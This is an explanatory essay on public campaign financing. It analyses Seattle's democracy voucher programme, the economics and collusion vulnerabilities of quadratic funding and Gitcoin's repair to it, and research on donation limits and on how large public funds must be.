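In 2015 Seattle voters approved a property tax of $3 million a year for ten years to pay for democracy vouchers. In a regular election year the city sends every registered voter four $25 vouchers. Other adult citizens and permanent residents can apply for them after living in the city for 30 days. Residents assign the vouchers to candidates by mail, online or through a campaign worker, and the city then pays the campaign.

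The Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2026 Candidate Toolkit* (2025) lists the conditions for candidates who choose to take part. They must collect signatures and donations of at least $10 from residents, attend three debates before each election, and keep to a donation limit and a spending cap. The cap for the primary and general elections together is $900,000 for mayor and $450,000 for a citywide council seat. Candidates cannot take money from anyone who has received more than $250,000 through city contracts in the past two years or spent more than $5,000 on lobbying the city in the past year, the donors with the most to gain from an official's favour. Organisations may not collect vouchers and deliver them in bulk.

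The programme cost $5.65 million in 2025, according to the commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*. Candidates received $3.71 million, and the rest went on staff, postage, outreach and other running costs. From 2020 to 2025 the programme cost an average of just under $3 million a year, and 42% of that was spent on running it. In August 2025, 59% of voters chose to renew the tax for another ten years, at $4.5 million a year. That is about $13 a year for the owner of a median home, according to Axios' *Seattle to vote on renewing Democracy Voucher Program* (2025).

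Opponents of renewing the tax argued that too few people took part to justify it (Cohen, 2025). In 2025 the commission mailed about 517,000 packets of vouchers, and 45,773 residents, or roughly 9%, used them. Candidates received only 41% of the $9 million the commission had made available.

The 2026 election was for a single council seat, so only District 5 residents got vouchers, according to Sanford's *Democracy Vouchers limited to D5 in Seattle's 2026 election* (2025). Each resident received two $50 vouchers. By early September, 2,982 residents had returned at least one, and three campaigns had received $268,850, according to the commission's *Democracy Voucher Program Update* (2026).

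### Donors, candidates and outside spending

The best evidence on donors comes from Griffith and Noonen's *Does Public Campaign Funding Crowd Out Private Donation Activity?*, which compares changes in Seattle's council elections with those in other cities in Washington and California over the first two election cycles with vouchers. Total contributions rose by 62% to 100%, depending on the comparison cities, and the number of donors rose by about 400%. Donors who gave less than $200 accounted for the whole increase. The University of Washington's *Seattle democracy vouchers increase donations, number of candidates in city elections* (2022) reported that more candidates ran as well.

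Nearly 10% of Seattle's registered voters were active in campaign finance by 2021, according to research by Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe described in Sludge's *New Book Examines Seattle Democracy Voucher Program's Success* (2025). Heerwig put the figure at about 8% in New York City, which has matched small donations for decades.

The number of contributors to citywide council candidates rose from 4,570 in 2015 to 15,031 in 2025, according to the city's *2025 Election Report* (Barnett, Grow and colleagues, 2026). The share giving less than $100 rose from 42% to 65%, and the share living outside Seattle fell from 32% to under 4%. Vouchers do not explain all of this, because the city also cut the maximum donation from $700 to $500 in 2017.

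Every winner in 2025 used vouchers, and challengers defeated the mayor, the city attorney and the council president. Katie Wilson raised $1.02 million, 78% of it from vouchers, and beat Mayor Bruce Harrell, who raised $1.16 million, by about 2,000 votes. Barnett and his colleagues credit the programme with making incumbents less secure. But they run it, Harrell also took vouchers, and a swing in public opinion could have produced the same result.

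Spending by outside groups, which advertise for or against candidates without giving them money, has grown faster than the candidates' own funds. In citywide races it rose from $556,000 in 2013 to $3.4 million in 2025, or from 17% to 62% of what candidates raised. In races for mayor it rose sixfold between 2009 and 2017, before mayoral candidates could use vouchers, so the programme cannot be the only cause. The programme's spending cap may still contribute by limiting how much candidates can spend in response. According to Sightline, the former councilmember Kshama Sawant stayed out of the programme because she feared that corporate groups would spend far more than it allowed her to. A participant who faces opposing spending above the cap can ask the commission to lift the cap. The mayor's renewal plan promised a working group in early 2026 on the role of political action committees, according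 to the Seattle Mayor's Office (2025).

These studies and records cover donors, money and candidates. They do not show that vouchers changed any council decision, or that firms with a stake in city policy now get less. Both effects would be reasonable to expect when officials owe their campaigns to thousands of residents, but they remain an inference.

### Why quadratic funding is efficient

Vouchers give everyone the same $100, so they cannot show how much a person cares. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a rule that can. Vitalik Buterin is a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl are economists. If *n* people give a project c₁, c₂ and so on, it receives

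F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A fund provided by a government or philanthropist pays the difference between that amount and the donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and the fund pays nothing.

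To see why this might be the right amount, suppose that a project with funding F is worth 2√F dollars to each of 100 people. One more dollar of funding is worth 1/√F dollars to each of them and 100/√F to all of them together. Funding should rise until one more dollar is worth only a dollar to the group, at F = 10,000. With ordinary donations, each person gives only until another dollar of funding is worth a dollar to her alone, at F = 1, so the group raises $1 for a project that should get $10,000.

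Under the quadratic rule, let S be the sum of the square roots. An extra dollar from person *i* raises the project's funding by S/√cᵢ. If v is what one more dollar of funding is worth to her, she gives until v · S/√cᵢ = 1, which means

v = √cᵢ/S.

Summed over all the donors, the right-hand side equals 1, because the square roots add up to S. The last dollar of funding is therefore worth exactly a dollar to everyone combined, however much their tastes differ. In the example, where each person gives $1, someone who gave nothing would save that dollar, but funding would fall to $9,801 and she would lose $2 in benefits.

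The proof assumes that donors ignore the tax that funds the match. If each of the 100 donors considered her 1% share of that tax, the project would receive only about $2,500. Buterin and colleagues expect this to matter less when a philanthropist funds the match. They also assume that each project's value is independent of the others. This assumption poorly describes election campaigns, their main proposed use, because one candidate's advertisements partly cancel another's.

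### Collusion

Suppose one person gives $1 to each of 100 others, who donate it to her project. She spends $100, and the project receives $10,000. If she gives them $100 each, she spends $10,000 and the project receives $1 million. She could do the same with fake accounts instead of helpers. The rule treats many donors as evidence that many people benefit, and a rich group can fake that evidence.

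Vouchers are harder to exploit in this way, since a backer's wealth adds nothing to the amount each resident controls.

| People acting together | Public money they direct with Seattle's vouchers | Project funding under the quadratic rule if each gives $1 | The same if a backer gives each of them $100 to donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
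| 1,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $100 million |

Seattle still has to guard against organised collection, because campaign workers gathered 42% of the vouchers returned in 2025. After early complaints about consultants paid to collect vouchers, the city required collectors to be campaign volunteers or staff, according to Hacks & Wonks' *Seattle's Democracy Voucher Program Faces Critical Renewal Vote in August Primary*.

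Some forms of collusion are unstable because each member gains by cheating. Buterin and colleagues consider 100 people who each give $1,000 to a sham project and share the proceeds, when the fund pays a tenth of the full quadratic amount. The project receives $1 million, or $10,000 per member. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of her share. This safeguard fails when one person owns the project. Each extra $1,000 donation then brings the owner $19,900, enough to pay the donor well, and an employer or trade association could check that people had donated. The rule is therefore most vulnerable to groups that are already good at organising.

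Repeated funding rounds also help colluders. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two project owners who back each other. If each has $100 and splits it equally between the two projects, both projects receive (2√50)² = $200, and each owner gains $100. If one owner instead puts all her money into her own project while the other still splits, she gains $191 and the other loses $50. Both would be tempted to cheat in a single round, but if more rounds will follow, each can punish cheating by withdrawing support next time, so the arrangement can last.

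### Repairs, and the rounds that tried them

Buterin and colleagues suggest checking identities, auditing small groups that receive large matches, and fining fraudsters far more than they gained. They also suggest weakening the match, so that a project receives

F = α(√c₁ + … + √cₙ)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + … + cₙ).

With α at 0.1, routing $100 through 100 people brings a project $1,090 instead of $10,000. They calculate that a fraudster needs at least 1/α identities to profit, which is ten here. But they leave out the second half of the formula, and including it makes two identities enough for a small profit.

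Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, first used quadratic funding in February 2019, with $25,000 in matching funds. Later rounds typically have $50,000 to $200,000. Gitcoin scales the matches to fit the budget, so a larger match for one project leaves less for the others. It vets projects, and most rounds limit the share that one project can take. To discourage fake accounts, it asks users to link social media accounts and pay a deposit in digital tokens. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) points out that these checks on accounts don't stop real people from colluding.

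Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that, even without collusion, the rule gives a project too much money if its donors care about one another. In the earlier example, suppose each of the 100 people values every other member's benefit at 1% of her own. Each then gives about $4, and the project receives about $39,600, four times the right amount. Six of the eight volunteer Gitcoin round managers the researchers interviewed said that the rule rewarded popularity too much.

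Their fix, connection-oriented quadratic funding, bases the match on agreement between groups instead of between individuals. For every pair of groups, it totals the donations from people who are only in the first group and the donations from people who are only in the second, then takes the square root of the two totals multiplied together. Suppose again that 100 people give $1 each. If they all belong to one group, the project gets no match and receives $100. If they come from ten separate groups of ten, it receives $1,000, and if they have no groups in common, it receives $10,000. An employer who routes money through her staff gains nothing, as long as the system has a record that they work for her.

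Gitcoin does not know that, so it treats the donors to each project as a group. People who all support the same few projects therefore count for less, whether they are colluding or reached the same opinion independently. One round manager complained about this. Colluders could also disguise themselves by making small donations to other projects, so the method makes cheating more expensive but does not prevent it.

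Gitcoin introduced the repair in late 2023, and its managers then used it in 32 of 38 rounds, alone or blended with the old rule, to give away about $4 million. All eight interviewees thought it distributed money better, although half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. This is good evidence that managers prefer the repair but weaker evidence that it stops collusion, because nobody measured fraud before and after, and the researchers, who designed the repair themselves, left colluders out of their simulations. In those simulations, which had 25 people in five groups and a single project, the repaired rule produced more total benefit than the original.

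### Limits on donations

A legal limit on donations costs the public little, since the government only has to enforce it. *Campaign Finance Regulation with Competing Interest Groups* (Ujhelyi, 2008) studies such a cap in a menu auction between two groups with opposite interests. Suppose the policies are worth the following.

| Policy | Worth to group A | Worth to group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
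| A's favourite | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Compromise | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 13 | 13 |

Group A would pay up to 9 to get its favourite instead of the compromise, so group B must be able to offer 9 to stop it. If B has only 8 to spend, A outbids it and gets its favourite. If the law caps donations at 5, both groups can offer 5, A for its favourite and B for the compromise, and an official who cares even slightly about the public breaks the tie in favour of the compromise. Ujhelyi proves that when the set of groups is fixed, any cap below the poorer group's budget leads to the best policy.

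The result can change once groups have to pay to organise. Suppose that organising costs A 6 and B 2. Without a cap, only A organises, because B knows it would lose. With the cap, B organises, and the best A could then win is the compromise, which is worth 5 to A, less than the 6 it would pay to organise. A therefore stays out, and B gets its own favourite, the worst of the three policies. After organising costs, society is still better off with the cap, by 11 to 8, because B costs less to organise.

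In another of his examples, the cap can only do harm. Group A values its favourite option at 14, group B values its own at 13, and each values the compromise at 10. Organising costs A 8 and B 7. Without a cap, neither group organises, because the payments needed to win would make it unprofitable, and the compromise stands. A cap of 2 limits those payments enough that both may organise. If they do, they still end up with the compromise, but they have spent 15 on organising.

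Ujhelyi concludes that replacing a biased policy with the compromise is worthwhile if the losing side lacked the money to compete, but not if it stayed out because organising was not worth it. After Missouri introduced contribution limits for its 2002 elections, business donations fell from $6.7 million to $2.2 million, while union donations fell only from $1.5 million to $1.3 million. This fits the prediction that a cap helps the poorer side, but it covers one state in one election cycle, and Ujhelyi treats it only as an illustration.

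Unlike the voucher studies, a study of donation limits in Colombia measured government decisions. *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?* (Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz, 2022) compared municipalities on either side of cut-offs in the rules that set the limits. Where the limits were looser, the winning candidate's donors received more public contracts. Those contracts were also more likely to run over their agreed cost, according to a summary of the study published by Oxford. The researchers attribute these results to looser limits letting a few top donors supply more of the winner's money.

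### How large a fund has to be

A public fund can weaken donors without matching all private spending. In Tullock's contest, where a candidate's chance of winning equals her share of total spending, suppose two candidates have $250,000 each. If a lobby gives one of them another $25,000, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%. If public money had brought each candidate's funds to $500,000, the same gift would raise her chance to only 51.2%. Doubling the candidates' funds roughly halves the effect of a donor's gift, so the fund has to be large compared with what one interest group would spend on one race.

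By that standard Seattle's vouchers are large enough to matter against direct donations but too small against outside spending. They supplied $3.2 million of the $5.5 million that citywide candidates raised in 2025, and participating candidates could take no more than a few hundred dollars from any one donor. But the two finalists for mayor received only $1.3 million in vouchers, while outside groups spent $2.4 million on the race, more than the finalists raised from all sources. A bigger fund would not help by itself, since candidates left most of the existing one unspent. The city would have to persuade more residents to use their vouchers, or make each voucher worth more and raise the spending cap.

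Seattle paid out about $7 for every packet of vouchers it mailed. At that rate, a national programme for about 260 million American adults would give candidates about $1.9 billion per election. That is just over a third of what interest groups spent on federal lobbying in 2025, and vouchers would not pay anyone to read a tariff schedule or argue with an agency. When a favour depends on a single vote, money held in reserve for an opponent raises the price of that favour more directly than vouchers do.

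Quadratic funding needs a far larger fund relative to private giving, because the match grows with the square of the number of donors. In the example with 100 people, the efficient outcome requires $9,900 of public money for every $100 of donations. If the fund covers only half the full match, the project receives about $2,550 instead of $10,000. If it covers a tenth, the project receives about $119, which is still more than 100 times what the same people would raise unaided. A smaller match also leaves colluders less to steal, so a government unsure of its identity checks has good reason to start with a partial match.
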